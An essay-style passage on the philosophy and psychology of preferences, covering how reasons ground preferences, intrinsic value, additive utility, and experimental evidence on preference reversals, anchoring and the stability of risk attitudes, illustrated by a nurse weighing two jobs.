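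Their defence of the second principle is less reassuring. They imagine a diner who prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant until he starts to care whether dinner includes Bordeaux wine. Neither place serves wine, yet his preference reverses. Dietrich and List answer that he must also have started to care whether the food is sophisticated, which is true of only one restaurant. That is plausible, but a theorist could explain away any counterexample by adding an unnoticed reason, so their answer needs independent evidence that the added reason affected his preference.

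### Which reasons should count

Ines could satisfy both principles whether she thinks only about pay or about both pay and evenings. Dietrich and List's model describes her correctly in either case, but it doesn't determine which of these reasons she should consider when she chooses. This matters because she would prefer a different job in each case.

Whether a reason motivates someone may have little to do with its importance. On one of the accounts that Dietrich and List mention, a reason motivates people when they focus on it. If the hospital's letter opens with the salary in large type, pay could become her only motivating reason for the afternoon. If she based her choice on whatever motivated her then, she would again be relying on a momentary evaluation, though one she could explain.

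She might try to avoid this by counting every reason that could ever motivate her. But envy or the wish to impress the neighbours with a car can motivate people, and someone who leaves these out has not obviously overlooked anything. Considering some reasons may also make people overlook others. Dietrich and List cite the sociologist Richard Titmuss, whose comparison of voluntary blood donation in Britain with paid donation in the United States suggested that people who think about a payment may lose sight of the good their donation does.

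Dietrich and List therefore distinguish motivating reasons from normative reasons, which bear on the preferences a person ought to have. The same mathematics applies if N, the set of a person's normative reasons, replaces M. In their example, a policymaker supports invading an oil-producing country because the invasion would make oil cheap. The prospect of cheap oil explains this preference but justifies it under hardly any mainstream theory of just war. The policymaker could also go wrong by giving the right reasons the wrong weights.

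The contents of N have to come from elsewhere. A theory of pure self-interest would include only features that affect Ines herself, so her time with patients would count only for what it does for her. A utilitarian theory would include the welfare of everyone affected. Both theories fit the model equally well, but neither is guaranteed to match what Ines cares about. A theorist who wants N to reflect what she cares about therefore needs principles for selecting among her own reasons, which Lumer's principles are meant to provide. His requirement that the basis be intrinsic would also remove some reasons that Dietrich and List allow, probably including pay, since few people want money for its own sake.

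The weights raise a similar question. Dietrich and List allow two readings of the weighing relation. It may record a person's judgements about which combinations of reasons are better, or only dispositions to prefer some combinations to others. If Ines asks whether her evenings should outweigh the money, telling her that she is disposed to choose as if they did doesn't help. The theorem can't help either, because it derives the weighing relation from her preferences, just as a representation theorem derives a utility function. If the relation records her judgements, she could at least be mistaken about the weights and correct them. Dietrich and List leave open whether deliberation can change a person's weights as well as the reasons that motivate them.

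Separating reasons from weights is useful even without an answer to these questions. If Ines and her sister agree on all the facts but still disagree about the jobs, they can work out what to discuss by finding out whether the sister ignores the patients or only gives them less weight.

### Other ways to connect reasons and preferences

The idea that people rank things by their features is older than this model. Dietrich and List credit the economist Kelvin Lancaster, who argued in 1966 that people's preferences among goods depend on the goods' characteristics, and the philosopher Philip Pettit, who discussed in 1991 how preferences depend on properties of the options. On this kind of view, Ines wants the clinic post because it has properties she wants in a job. In Dietrich and List's model, a person weighs whole combinations of properties rather than adding up the attraction of each one,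 so a property can have different effects in different combinations.

Their reasons are also either true or false of an option, whereas pay comes in amounts. In *Preference Based on Reasons* (2012), the psychologist Daniel Osherson and the philosopher Scott Weinstein use graded scales instead. In their example, a person thinking of buying a fire alarm imagines the same home, furniture and cat with an alarm and without one. The person then compares the two situations on separate utility scales, such as safety and cost, and on a further scale that takes several reasons into account. Their logic has a separate preference symbol for each set of reasons, so "better for safety" and "better for safety and money together" are different statements.

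It can also express reasons about reasons. In one example, a buyer has a financial interest in low-powered cars being the safer choice, because those cars are cheaper.

The logic does not specify how to combine the scales. Suppose the situation with the alarm scores 9 for safety and 4 for money, and the situation without it scores 5 and 6. The alarm wins by 6.5 to 5.5 if the person averages the scores, but loses by 4 to 5 if the person goes by the lowest score. Osherson and Weinstein consider both methods, as well as the median and the maximum, and show that different logical laws hold for each. For instance, an option that is better in one respect and equal in the other always has a higher average, but its lowest score may be the same.

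The result also depends on the units, which are arbitrary. If someone multiplied all the money scores by five, the averages would be 14.5 with the alarm and 17.5 without it, which would favor having no alarm. Anyone who averages therefore has to decide how much money a given amount of safety is worth, and that amounts to choosing the weights.

A majority vote among the scales avoids this problem because it uses only the order on each scale. But Osherson and Weinstein point out that it can produce cycles. Suppose Ines ranks three jobs, from best to worst, as A, B, C by pay; B, C, A by free evenings; and C, A, B by time with patients. Two of her three reasons favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A. She would be in the stamp collector's position, although her ranking on each scale is consistent.

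Osherson and Weinstein's basic logic does not link the scale for one set of reasons to the scale for another. Dietrich and List's two principles do, which makes their theory more informative about how preferences change. Osherson and Weinstein, however, can represent differences of degree directly and compare ways of combining them.

### Reasons that interact

Two reasons that each favour an option can together count against it. In an example from Osherson and Weinstein, someone enjoys dining with people who live luxuriously and admires people who preach self-restraint. Jim lives more luxuriously than Jack and also preaches self-restraint more. But the combination makes Jim a hypocrite, so the person would rather dine with Jack.

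In Dietrich and List's general model, a weighing relation can rank luxury alone and self-restraint alone above no reasons, but rank the two together below no reasons. Simply adding up weights could not produce this ranking, because two positive numbers have a positive sum. In philosophy, "holism" about reasons is the view that a reason's force depends on which other reasons are present.

In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List identify a stronger principle that would rule out such interactions by requiring a preference between two options to stay the same whenever the added reasons are true of both options or of neither. Suppose Ines is choosing between two jobs that both leave her evenings free. One pays more, and the other gives her more time for patients. Under this principle, her ranking could not change when free evenings begin to matter to her. But it might change if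 she needs money to enjoy them. For this reason, Dietrich and List generally defend only the weaker principle.

Allowing reasons to interact makes preferences harder to specify. A theorist needs only ten weights for ten reasons that do not interact, but if any of them may interact, there can be up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to rank. Criteria seemed better than single wishes because they settle new cases, but they do this much less well if the effect of each one depends on all the others. For example, knowing that Ines values free evenings and higher pay would not even tell us that she prefers a job with both to a job with one.

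Treating hypocrisy as a third reason with a large negative weight would restore simple addition, and it is a natural way to describe Jim. But a theorist who is free to invent a new reason for every awkward combination can make addition fit any set of numerical weights, just as Maurice could remove any cycle by redescribing his outcomes. The extra reason is acceptable if the person really objects to hypocrisy. One test is whether it also explains other choices, such as whom the person votes for.

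### Reasons that cannot be ranked

Ines may also find that neither time with patients nor higher pay outweighs the other. This need not mean that they are equally good. If they were, an extra £100 a year at the hospital would lead her to choose the hospital. If she is still undecided after the rise, her weighing relation does not rank the two.

Dietrich and List assume complete rankings for simplicity but allow for such gaps, which then appear in the person's preferences. Economists often argue that gaps can't last, because a person can be forced to choose. If Ines is offered the two jobs and a much worse third option, she will take one of the two jobs. *Reasons, Rationality and Preferences* (Yasgur, 2011) discusses an objection by the economist Michael Mandler. In the forcing argument for completeness, preferences are choices, whereas in the usual argument for transitivity they are judgements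 about what makes a person better off. Mandler concludes that no single reading of "preference" supports both requirements. If Ines picks the hospital to avoid something worse, her choice does not show that she judges it better than the clinic.

Lumer is less troubled by gaps in people's rankings. He thinks that people hesitate to rank some options because they can do so only inaccurately, and that under time pressure they rely on a rough idea of each option's worth. He also rejects the economist Amartya Sen's proposal that a person with such gaps may choose any option if no alternative ranks above it. Lumer objects that this treats ignorance as evidence, since not knowing that the clinic is worse than the hospital is no reason to think it is at least as good.

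His objection is strong if Ines has definite weights that she has not yet worked out, because more thought may then improve her choice. It is weaker if nothing she cares about settles the comparison. She would then have no further fact to discover, and a ranking she made under pressure would not express her underlying reasons.

Many choices can be settled despite gaps of this kind. Suppose higher pay is worth 2 to Ines, time with patients is worth anything from 1 to 4, and the two values add up. She can't rank a job that offers only the higher pay against one that offers only the time with patients. But a job that offers both is better than either, whichever number in the range she uses. A theory based on her reasons can recommend that job if it is available, and otherwise should allow her to take either of the other two.

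## What gives something value for its own sake, if preferences do?

The last calculation gave higher pay a value of 2, but Ines probably wants the money only for what it buys. If she keeps asking why she wants each thing, she will eventually reach something she wants for no further purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* describes intrinsic value as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake", and calls all other value extrinsic. Philosophers disagree about whether things have intrinsic value because people prefer them, or people should prefer them because they are already good.

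### Valuable because preferred, or preferred because valuable

On a preference-based account, mastering her profession has intrinsic value for Ines because she would prefer mastering it to not mastering it even if it led to nothing else. Counting blades of grass has intrinsic value for anyone who wants to do it for its own sake, and for no one else.

On a fitting-attitude account, something is good if it is fitting, or correct, to want it. Other philosophers treat goodness as a basic property that nobody can analyse further. According to *value theory* (2014), these two groups disagree less than they seem to, because both usually accept that people have reason to desire what is good and differ only over whether some more fundamental fact explains this. Unlike defenders of the preference-based account, both groups can say that the grass counter wants something not worth wanting.

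Fitting-attitude accounts match the way people deliberate. When Ines wonders whether mastery is worth having, she thinks about nursing, not about her own desires. But suppose a millionaire promises her a fortune if she comes to want, for its own sake, to count blades of grass. She now has an excellent reason to want this, although counting grass is no better than before. Defenders of fitting attitudes have to exclude such reasons, which is hard to do without relying on a prior idea of what is good. The preference-based account has the opposite difficulty, because it implies that counting grass would become valuable for Ines if a pill gave her the desire.

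Desire-based and value-based approaches can be combined. Heathwood, in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, argues that someone can explain pleasure and welfare in terms of desire and still hold that only facts about value give people reasons to act. The preference-based account is attractive for a theory of rational choice because it needs no prior list of good things. It also can't imply that people should choose something they don't want because it is supposedly good for them.

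Von Wright's distinction between extrinsic preferences, which have reasons behind them, and intrinsic ones, which do not, fits this account well. One person may prefer red wine to white extrinsically, because a doctor recommended it, while another prefers it intrinsically and simply likes it better. A fitting-attitude theorist would say that intrinsic preferences do have reasons, which lie in the thing preferred rather than in what it leads to.

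Wanting something for its own sake is also different from wanting it for one's own sake. In *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, Barrett notes that a parent can want a child to win an award for the child's sake or for the parent's, and uses this distinction to limit which desires bear on a person's welfare. If Ines wants to spend her evenings with her father partly for his sake, only part of that desire bears on her own welfare, though all of it bears on what it is rational for her to choose.

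### Adding up what an outcome contains

If a person's intrinsic preferences determine what has value for them, the person can work out the value of an outcome from the things in it that they want for their own sake. Weirich (2015), in *Intrinsic Utility's Compositionality*, defends a central part of this procedure. The person lists their basic intrinsic desires and aversions and gives each a number, its intrinsic utility, which is positive for desires and negative for aversions. They then add up the numbers for all the desires and aversions an outcome would realise, and weight the totals by probability as usual.

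Some intrinsic desires are not basic. Ines might want comfort and mastery, each for its own sake. She then also wants the combination of the two, and not as a means to anything else. But she wants the combination because she wants its parts, so her desire for it is not basic and isn't counted separately.

Leaving aside her time with patients for now, suppose she lists three things: living in comfort (20), mastering her profession (30) and spending her evenings with her father (35). Both jobs pay enough for comfort. Only a promotion would give her the specialised work she needs to master her profession, and only the clinic would leave her evenings free.

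| Outcome | Comfort | Mastery | Evenings with her father | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, promoted | 20 | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| Hospital, not promoted | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Clinic | 20 | 0 | 35 | 55 |

With a 60% chance of promotion, the hospital is worth 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38. The clinic is worth 55, so she should choose the clinic. An aversion would be counted in the same way. If she hated supervising other people and valued it at −10, promotion would be worth 40 and the hospital would be worth 32.

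The zero on this scale marks things she is indifferent to having or lacking, so it is not arbitrary, unlike the zero of an ordinary utility function. Subtracting 50 from each of the three numbers would leave the differences between them unchanged, but comfort would become −30, mastery −20 and the evenings −15. The hospital would then total −42 and the clinic −45, and the recommendation would switch. Adding the numbers works only if the person can say what is worth having at all, as well as which things are better than others.

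The sum also leaves out most of the world, such as the weather on Jupiter, which will be the same whichever job Ines takes. Weirich defends such shortcuts. Decision theorists often evaluate an option by the whole world that would result from it, and he divides that world into the option's consequences and everything else. He argues that an ideal agent who is intrinsically indifferent between the consequences of two options should also be intrinsically indifferent between the two worlds. From this, and the existence of intrinsic utilities that respect such indifference, he derives that the intrinsic utility of the world depends on the intrinsic utilities of its parts. The result applies to ordinary people to the extent that they resemble ideal agents.

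### How a derived preference can change the answer

Ines also wants the promotion itself, and she may well value it at 30 because it would bring her mastery. If she adds this to the list as a fourth item, the value of the outcome in which the hospital promotes her rises from 50 to 80, and the hospital's expected utility becomes 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56. The hospital now beats the clinic by one point, although Ines has learned nothing and wants nothing new. She has counted mastery twice, once directly and once as the value of the promotion.

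A theorist therefore has to keep derived preferences out of the basis, as Lumer required in 1998. *theorizing about desire* (2008) reaches the same conclusion from a case similar to the petrol one, where someone is tempted to eat a plastic apple. A desire for a pleasant taste or good nutrition, together with the false belief that the apple is real, explains both the temptation and why the person stops on discovering the plastic.

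Some useful things also belong on the list. Kusser and Spohn mention that money can acquire an "intrinsic magic" for people who also want it for a comfortable life. Ines might similarly like the title of senior nurse for its own sake. To find out, she could imagine getting the same specialised work without the title. If she would still give up something to have the title, it has some intrinsic utility for her, but only as much as she would give up. An entry of 5 would bring the hospital's total to 41, which is still lower than the clinic's.

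### When the parts do not add up

Even a list without derived preferences may give the wrong total, because the value of one thing can depend on another. Suppose a man wants both himself and his brother to live in comfort. His brother's comfort alone is worth 20 to him. His own comfort alone is worth only 5, because he would be ashamed of living well while his brother was poor. Comfort for both of them is worth 40, which is more than the sum of the two.

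| | Brother comfortable | Brother poor |
|---|---|---|
| Man comfortable | 40 | 5 |
| Man poor | 20 | 0 |

If these values were additive, his own comfort would contribute the same amount in both columns, but it contributes 20 in one and 5 in the other.

A choice between two gambles would reveal the difference. One coin toss makes both brothers comfortable or both poor. The other makes only one of them comfortable, and the coin decides which. Each brother has an even chance of comfort in either gamble, so anyone who values an outcome by adding the separate values of each brother's comfort must be indifferent between the two. This man values the first at 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 0 = 20 and the second at 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 12.5.

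He could make the values add up again by listing a separate aversion, worth −15, to living better than his brother. As in the case of Jim, the hypocrite someone would rather not dine with, this is acceptable if the aversion is real and also affects other choices, such as how he divides an inheritance. Otherwise he should assign numbers to combinations. Weirich concludes that the value of the whole depends on the values of the parts, which is a weaker claim than that it equals their sum.

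In his article on intentions, Lumer also takes the total desirability of an event to be a sum of intrinsic desirabilities, and he mentions three conditions that are hard to guarantee. The items must be independent in value, which the brothers' comfort is not. They must not overlap, as "evenings with her father" and "Sunday dinners with her father" would. And the list must be complete. Ines's list is incomplete if she wants to get to know her patients for its own sake. Adding that item would only increase the clinic's lead, but she could not have known that before she checked.

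### When wanting something changes how much it satisfies

So far, every item on Ines's list has had a value she could write down before calculating anything. Many people would add something like enjoying their work. Kusser and Spohn (1992), in *The Utility of Pleasure is a Pain for Decision Theory*, argue that the usual calculation can fail when the outcomes include mental states like this, which a person wants for their own sake.

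Decision theorists normally work backwards from effects to causes. They begin with the intrinsic utilities of the possible results, multiply each by its probability given some earlier event, and add up the products to get the extrinsic utility of that event. Any intrinsic utility it has of its own is added on top. They repeat this until they reach the actions open to the person. If Ines cares only about being satisfied in her work, and gives satisfaction 100 and its absence 0, then

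U(promotion) = 100 × P(satisfied, given promotion).

The procedure depends on her knowing the probability before she knows the utility. Kusser and Spohn deny that she always can, because how much she wants the promotion may affect how much it satisfies her. For example, two men watch the Denver Broncos score the first touchdown in the 1988 Super Bowl, and one is delighted while the other gets nervous, because they want different teams to win. A woman who was miserable about a pregnancy two years ago is happy about her present one, because this time she wanted a baby.

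In the pregnancy case, the woman's desire for a baby affects her happiness in two ways. First, it leads her to stop using contraception, so she becomes pregnant and is happy. This effect causes no problem, because once we know that she has stopped using contraception, knowing how much she wanted a baby doesn't change our estimate of her chance of becoming pregnant. In probability terms, the action screens off the desire. The second effect occurs entirely in her mind. Given that she is pregnant, she is happier because she wanted to be, and no action or outside event screens off this effect.

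The probability of satisfaction therefore depends on the strength of the desire, which is what the calculation was supposed to deliver. If x is how much Ines wants the promotion, the equation becomes

x = 100 × P(satisfied, given promotion and given that she wants it to degree x).

Suppose that her chance of being satisfied is 80% if she wants the promotion to degree 50 or more, and 20% if she wants it less. Then x = 80 solves the equation, because wanting the promotion that much makes satisfaction 80% likely. By the same reasoning, x = 20 solves it too. If the clinic is worth 55 on the same scale and the hospital guarantees the promotion, Ines should take the hospital post if x = 80 and the clinic post if x = 20, but the equation gives no reason to prefer either solution.

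She might try to avoid this problem by treating the strength of her desire as uncertain. If she thinks it is equally likely to be 20 or 80, her overall chance of satisfaction is 50%, so the promotion is worth 50 to her. But then she knows that she wants it to degree 50, so she is no longer uncertain. And someone who wants it to degree 50 has an 80% chance of satisfaction, which would make it worth 80.

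There may also be no solution. Some people enjoy only what they didn't strongly want. If Ines's chances were 80% when her desire for the promotion was below 50 and 20% otherwise, then any low value for x would imply a high one, and vice versa.

Kusser and Spohn present their argument as a modern version of one by Joseph Butler, the eighteenth-century English bishop. Against the idea that people pursue only their own happiness, Butler argued that we delight in things "because we have particular affections towards them", and that without those affections self-love would have nothing to pursue except avoiding pain. Kusser and Spohn make the same point about choosing a profession. A person can't decide by working out how satisfying each profession would be, because the satisfaction depends partly on how much the person wants to belong to that profession.

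The problem arises for anyone who gives intrinsic utility to some mental states, even alongside other things, so abandoning hedonism does not remove it. Defining utility as expected satisfaction, without reference to desires, does not help either. Expecting to enjoy something can affect whether one enjoys it, so a person would have to know what to expect in order to know what to expect. Defining satisfaction as getting what one wants also fails, because people often get what they wanted and are not satisfied.

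Kusser and Spohn support their causal claim with everyday examples but no measurements, and the effect must often be small. They allow that someone who tries an exotic dish and dislikes it can simply revise the estimate, provided that wanting the dish did not alter its taste. An injection probably hurts about as much however the patient feels about it. Even where desire does have an effect, it may be too small to change the choice. If desire could move Ines's chance of satisfaction only between 40% and 45%, every solution would lie between 40 and 45, and the clinic would be the better choice at 55. The circle leaves her without an answer only when there is no solution, or when some solutions lie above the alternative and others below it.

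Kusser and Spohn doubt that people could use the seemingly obvious remedy of choosing the highest solution. Most of us have no idea how satisfying free climbing would be if we really wanted to be free climbers, and nobody can adopt a desire just because a calculation shows it would be best. Kusser and Spohn think the equation is more useful as a description of learning. When the thrill of rock 'n' roll fades, a fan's desire for it no longer matches the satisfaction it brings. The equation does not determine what has to change, but it gives the fan grounds to criticise the desire by his or her own standards.

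This result complicates the rule that only intrinsic preferences belong in the basis. In the profession case, a person may have no intrinsic desire to be a lawyer, wanting only the income and the satisfaction. But the desire to be a lawyer can't be calculated from the desire for satisfaction, because it helps determine how much satisfaction there will be. A theorist who removes the desire to be a lawyer as derived, and then tries to recover it from the remaining preferences, may find two answers or none.

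### Pleasure alone, or several things?

A hedonist about motivation thinks the only things anyone wants for their own sake are pleasure and the absence of pain. On this view, Ines wants comfort, mastery and evenings with her father for the pleasure they bring. A pluralist thinks people want several things for their own sake.

On a preference-based account, what has intrinsic value for people is a psychological question, because it depends on what they want for its own sake. If they want only pleasure for its own sake, then only pleasure has intrinsic value for them, but if they want other things in this way, those have it too. A fitting-attitude theorist, who ties value to what is worth wanting, can say that people want many things for their own sake but that only pleasure is worth wanting in this way.

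Lumer (2007), in *An Empirical Theory of Practical Reasons and Its Use for Practical Philosophy*, defends pluralism as part of a theory of how people form intentions. According to this theory, an intention is a belief that some action is the best available, and people reach such beliefs from their intrinsic desires and probability estimates. He also argues that theories of rational choice run into problems unless they rest on an empirical account of this kind.

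Much of the evidence in Lumer's article on intentions comes from psychological research on how people decide. Psychologists who trace people's thoughts during a decision find that people use many strategies. Someone looking for a flat may rule out everything above a certain rent, or compare flats two at a time, or take the first that has an attraction and no obvious drawback. Lumer infers that people have no single formula for what is best. These findings are good evidence against the idea that everyone consciously computes expected utility, but they have little bearing on hedonism, because a person who wants only pleasure could use all these shortcuts to find it.

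In *Emotional Decisions*, Lumer (2012) argues that strong emotions create short-lived intrinsic desires that do not aim at pleasure. A person in a rage, for example, wants to hurt the aggressor. This could explain why people sometimes do things in anger that they know they will regret. If they cared only about their total pleasure, and expected the regret to outweigh the satisfaction, they should hold back.

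The hedonist can reply that rage is itself unpleasant and that hitting back brings relief, which an angry person overrates because it is immediate. Lumer's theory gives this reply some support, because satisfaction is also part of his explanation. He holds that the induced desires take up the values inherent in satisfying emotions coupled with the present one. To decide between the two accounts, we would need to know whether the angry person would accept relief that left the aggressor unhurt, for example from a sedative. Someone who refuses the sedative and keeps looking for the aggressor seems to want more than relief.

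Hedonists can also appeal to how people make decisions. *Pleasure and Desire* describes a "near-ubiquitous role" for pleasure and displeasure in decision making, which the standard explanation of action by beliefs and desires overlooks. But pleasure can influence a choice without being its goal. On Fehige's account, desiring something partly consists in being pleased by the thought of it, but the thing desired can still be the happiness of one's children. Even if the thought of her father's company pleases Ines and moves her to take the clinic job, pleasure may not be her goal.

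In a harder test, what a person wants differs from what would give her the most pleasure. Suppose Ines can have her father recover from an illness while she wrongly believes he is still suffering, or have him go on suffering while she believes he is well. She will forget the choice immediately after making it. If she chooses his recovery, she gives up years of peace of mind for something she will never know about. A hedonist can point to the moment of pleasure she gets from choosing well, but that is very little compared with those years. The hedonist could also call her choice irrational, but would then be making a claim about what she should want, and conceding that she wants something other than her own pleasure.

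Kusser and Spohn come close to the hedonist's view. They hold that a person who wants something must believe that getting it will be satisfying, and that it is foolish to keep the desire without this belief unless there are overriding reasons, such as moral ones. The writer who spent her last months finishing a book for readers after her death is a difficult case for them, because she did not expect to live to enjoy its success and was not obviously acting out of duty or foolishness.

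Butler's argument is also a bigger problem for the hedonist than for the pluralist. If Ines wanted only satisfaction, the value of every job would depend on how much she wanted it, and she might have no starting point for valuing any of them. But she also wants her father's company for its own sake, so she can give the clinic some value before she asks how satisfied she would be there.

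## Is there a stable set of preferences beneath changing answers?

Putting a value on her father's company helps Ines only if she would give roughly the same value when asked in a different way or a month later. Psychologists and economists have tested how steady such answers are, mostly with gambles, household goods and short unpleasant experiences. They find that people often reverse an answer within an hour if the question changes, but that some of what people report about themselves stays fairly steady for years.

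### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

One bet offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Another offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The first pays $3.95 on average and the second $3.94. Psychologists call the safer kind a P bet, for probability, and the kind with the bigger prize a $ bet.

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bets and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had 261 male undergraduates choose between bets like these and later price each bet separately. Many chose the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet. In the first of three experiments, 127 of 173 students did this for every pair in which they had chosen the P bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount to win and adjusting downward. If they adjust too little, they end up with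 a higher price when they start from $16 than when they start from $4. When choosing between the bets, people have no reason to start from the amount to win, and the chance of winning influences them more. Their *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

No utility function fits these answers if each price is the sum that the person considers exactly as good as the bet. Suppose a woman chooses the P bet over the $ bet but prices the P bet at $3.50 and the $ bet at $5. Her preferences are then circular, like the stamp collector's, because she is indifferent between the $ bet and $5, prefers $5 to $3.50, is indifferent between $3.50 and the P bet, and prefers the P bet to the $ bet.

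The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They suspected, among other things, that people had answered carelessly because little was at stake. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they compared a group that played for real money with one that did not. When people in the group without real money chose the P bet, they priced the $ bet higher 56% of the time. With real money, this reversal became more common, at 70% (69 of 99). The opposite reversal was rarer in the real-money group, where people who chose the $ bet priced the P bet higher only 13% of the time (22 of 174).

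Carelessness is a poor explanation for why one kind of reversal occurred 69 times and the other 22. If people slipped equally often in choosing and in pricing, the two kinds would be about equally common. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, by Graham Loomes and Ganna Pogrebna, allows people's answers to vary at random and still finds a systematic gap. People's answers were fairly regular within each task, but their choices were inconsistent with their prices.

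Collins and James (2015) describe how Cox and Grether reduced preference reversals by having people value bets in markets with several participants. But this also turned a private judgement into a market transaction, so it is hard to know whether the market corrected a mistake or only gave people a new setting to respond to.

### Prices from random digits

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six goods at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that their answers could lead to real purchases. Although the digits contained no information about keyboards, students with digits in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 among those in the bottom fifth.

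The students also ranked related products consistently. More than 95% offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better of two wines. In a second experiment, people heard an annoying noise and said whether they would listen to it again for a payment, which was 10 cents in one group and 50 cents in the other. When they then named their own price, the 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for about 40. The arbitrary first figure affected the prices people named later, but both groups wanted more for a longer noise.

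This consistency is weaker evidence of stable preferences than it seems, because an anchor that changes what a student would pay for the keyboard also changes its rank among everything else she could buy, even if it stays above the trackball. A student who would pay $56 for the keyboard ranks it above anything else she could get for $50, while a student who would pay $16 ranks it below many of those things.

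Anchors do not always have such large effects. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only weak effects with common consumer goods and lotteries. The keyboard example shows how far an anchor can move a price, but the salary at which Ines would switch jobs may be harder to move.

### Pain felt and pain remembered

Even someone whose only concern is to avoid pain can give conflicting answers about which of two experiences is better. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (*Back to Bentham?*, 1997) distinguish an outcome's decision utility, its weight in a person's decisions, from its experienced utility, how pleasant or unpleasant it is to live through. They imagine a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a shock. He forgets the shock every day and is indifferent between the toasters every morning, so they have equal decision utility despite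 their different experienced utilities.

People with normal memories can make a similar mistake. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 people put a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial began the same way, then continued for another 30 seconds while the water warmed gradually to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When they could choose which trial to repeat, 69% chose the long one, as did 65% in a second run with 37 new people.

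Most participants recorded a clear fall in pain during the extra half minute, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4 on a scale that ended at 14. If their pain fell steadily, the extra period added about 6.45 × 30 = 194 units to their total pain. But across several studies, people's judgements of a remembered episode roughly followed the average of its worst moment and its end, and its length made little difference. If the pain was at its worst after 60 seconds, that average was 8.5 for the short trial and (8.5 + 4.4) / 2 = 6.45 for the long one. Of the 21 people who recorded a clear fall, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11.

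Interviews gave no sign that anyone wanted more pain, and most participants knew which trial had been longer. They repeated the one whose memory they disliked less. When the researchers described a long and a short trial side by side as hypothetical options, people almost always picked the short one. We can therefore criticise the choice of the long trial using only the participants' own aim of avoiding pain.

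Other cases are less clear, because people can care about their memories too. In a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute longer in half of them. For many patients this extra minute hurt less than what came before, and the group as a whole judged the procedure less unpleasant than the other patients did. Someone might accept an extra minute of discomfort for a better memory, especially if that memory made her more willing to return for a test that could save her life. Kahneman and colleagues apply their measure only where a separate value judgement makes experienced utility the relevant standard, and they do not claim that only pleasure and pain matter.

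### What stays the same for years

Laboratory reversals happen within an hour or so, so they don't show whether people also have lasting tendencies. The most extensive evidence concerns attitudes to risk. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 57 samples from long-running surveys, with 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of risk preference. Some measures asked people how willing they were to take risks, some asked how often they did risky things such as smoking or drinking, and some were tasks such as choosing between lotteries.

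Bagaïni and colleagues estimated the reliability of each kind of measure, meaning the share of the differences between people that is not random error. They also calculated how closely different measures of the same kind agreed, expressed as a correlation. A correlation of 1 means that two measures put everyone in the same relative position, and 0 means that one does not help predict the other.

| Measure | Average reliability | Average correlation with others of its kind |
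|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported frequency of risky behaviour | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Answers to questionnaires were much steadier than behaviour in the tasks, and only slightly less steady than measures of major personality traits. The average for reported behaviour covers a wide range, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks. People's answers also resembled their earlier ones less as the years passed. These figures describe people's positions relative to each other, so a measure could look perfectly stable even if everybody became more cautious with age by the same amount.

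Different kinds of measures agreed poorly, with average correlations of around 0.1 or lower, so people's stated willingness to take risks revealed very little about which lotteries they chose. Random error alone would not produce so weak a link, because in the standard model of measurement, two measures with reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25 can still correlate at up to √(0.61 × 0.25), or about 0.39. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed.

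They suggest several reasons for the mismatch. People have different opportunities to take risks, and someone without a car can't drive dangerously. Heavy drinking may reflect addiction more than a taste for risk. A lottery task may depend on skill with numbers, and its rigid format may leave little room for personal differences. A questionnaire lets people draw on memories of many occasions, which makes their answers steadier. But a steady answer to "are you a person who takes risks?" may reflect a steady self-image, and it does not determine which of two jobs the person should take.

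### Preferences made for the occasion

Paul Slovic, who discovered preference reversals with Lichtenstein, argues in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no ready-made ranking to consult. They construct an answer when asked, and the form of the question affects how. A question about price draws attention to money, so people tend to put a higher price on the bet with the big prize. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether the choice or the price reveals what the person preferred before the experiment.

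People may still construct their answers from lasting attitudes. Kim (2012), in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, argues that people construct the preferences they use in deliberation case by case, and that these preferences are distinct from their stable background attitudes. Nobody can consider everything they care about at once. The goal a person adopts for a particular decision helps determine what is relevant to it, so the same background attitudes can yield different preferences.

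Ines's reasons could stay the same while her answers reversed. Suppose she scores the jobs for pay and for free evenings. When she chooses between the jobs, she gives the two scores equal weight. When a recruiter asks what each job is worth to her in pounds, the question makes her think about money, and she gives pay three times as much weight as free evenings.

| Job | Pay | Evenings | Total when she chooses | Total when she names a sum |
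|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 8 | 2 | 10 | 26 |
| Clinic | 5 | 7 | 12 | 22 |

She picks the clinic but puts a higher value on the hospital. Both answers rest on the same two reasons and the same scores. A theory that takes her reasons as basic can explain the reversal, but it can't recommend a job until it has settled which weights to use. (Experiments on choice blindness, in which people defend choices they did not make, suggest that people sometimes construct their reasons as well.)

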